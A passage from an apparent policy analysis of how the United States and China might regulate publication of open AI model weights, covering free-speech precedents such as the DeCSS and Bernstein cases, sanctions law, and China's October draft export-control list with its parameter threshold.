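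MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach users, companies and data centres abroad. He proposes cooperating with China on narrow common dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI. The two countries already cooperate against child pornography networks and online scam centres, and had planned to begin AI safety talks in September. He predicts that the United States would have more influence in such talks if every model had to pass American safety tests before entering the American market. This is plausible, but it assumes that China values access to that market more than freedom to publish.

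A restriction can also move a risk elsewhere. A second article in Just Security predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China, and would lead governments, universities and start-ups to build on Chinese models instead. Many of these users cannot afford to develop their own models or to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. Qwen's popularity makes the prediction believable, but it is about a broad shutdown. If only one dangerous American model were withheld and others remained available, these users would have much less reason to switch.

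### Whether publishing weights is free speech

American law protects publication more strongly than most other business activity. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

The closest precedents involve computer code. In the DeCSS case, the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech but upheld the order against Eric Corley because the law targeted what the program did, not any ideas it expressed. A government could defend a restriction on weights the same way, by arguing that the restriction targets a model's ability to design a pathogen rather than any opinion.

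In an earlier case, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish encryption source code online. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, partly because officials had broad discretion to refuse a licence and applicants had no prompt way to take the decision to court. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The ruling is therefore not binding, but it indicates which features of a licensing system judges may find objectionable.

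Bernstein wanted to share his ideas with other mathematicians, and programmers can read source code to learn how a method works. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, but researchers use software to study published weights. Developers sometimes publish weights for that purpose, so a court might still protect publication.

The legal answer may depend on which choke point the government regulates. An order that stops Amazon from selling access to K3 looks like ordinary business regulation, while a requirement to get permission before publishing weights looks more like the licensing system in Bernstein's case. The permission requirement is the rule most likely to prevent copies from spreading, but it could also be the hardest to defend in court.

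Sharma doubts that a true download ban would be lawful. Since 1988, American sanctions law has barred the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict imports of "informational materials", such as books and films. Federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning TikTok. It is uncertain whether model weights would qualify. Congress could pass a new law that names weights, but the First Amendment would still apply.

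### China's draft export rules

The Chinese government can stop a developer in Beijing from publishing a model's weights, which Washington cannot do. Sharma reported in September that the Chinese government was considering export controls on the weights of the country's most advanced models. On October 16 the commerce ministry published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, including 23 in AI (商务部, 2026).

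The draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to the business news site Caixin (*中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术*, 2026). Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, is above that limit. But the draft excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, so it does not try to recall existing weights. A ministry spokesperson said that future open-source releases would get automatic licences, in most cases approved as soon as the exporter files.

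The ministry accepted comments until November 15. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license foreigners to use it. They must name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. These requirements suit a contract between two companies, but a developer that uploads weights for anyone to download cannot name the recipients, so the ministry may need a different procedure for such releases.

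The automatic licence suggests that Beijing doesn't intend to stop open releases now. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, 19 days after the draft appeared, though this is only one release and Moonshot had promised the weights in October.

China could tighten the rules later. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps people find software flaws. Officials may eventually have to decide how to treat a general model that is very good at both tasks. An automatic licence also gives them a record of each planned release, and they could start refusing some releases without creating a new system.

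The parameter limit would be a crude way to do this. A developer could train a model with 1.9 trillion parameters for longer and still publish it, and a well-trained smaller model can be more capable than an older large one. The government also has reasons to allow more releases. Sharma argues that free weights bring foreign users to Chinese cloud services and, eventually, Chinese chips, and that these users come to depend on the next release more than on the files they already have. If China refused permission for that release, foreign users could keep K3.1 Pro but would have to look elsewhere for a better model.
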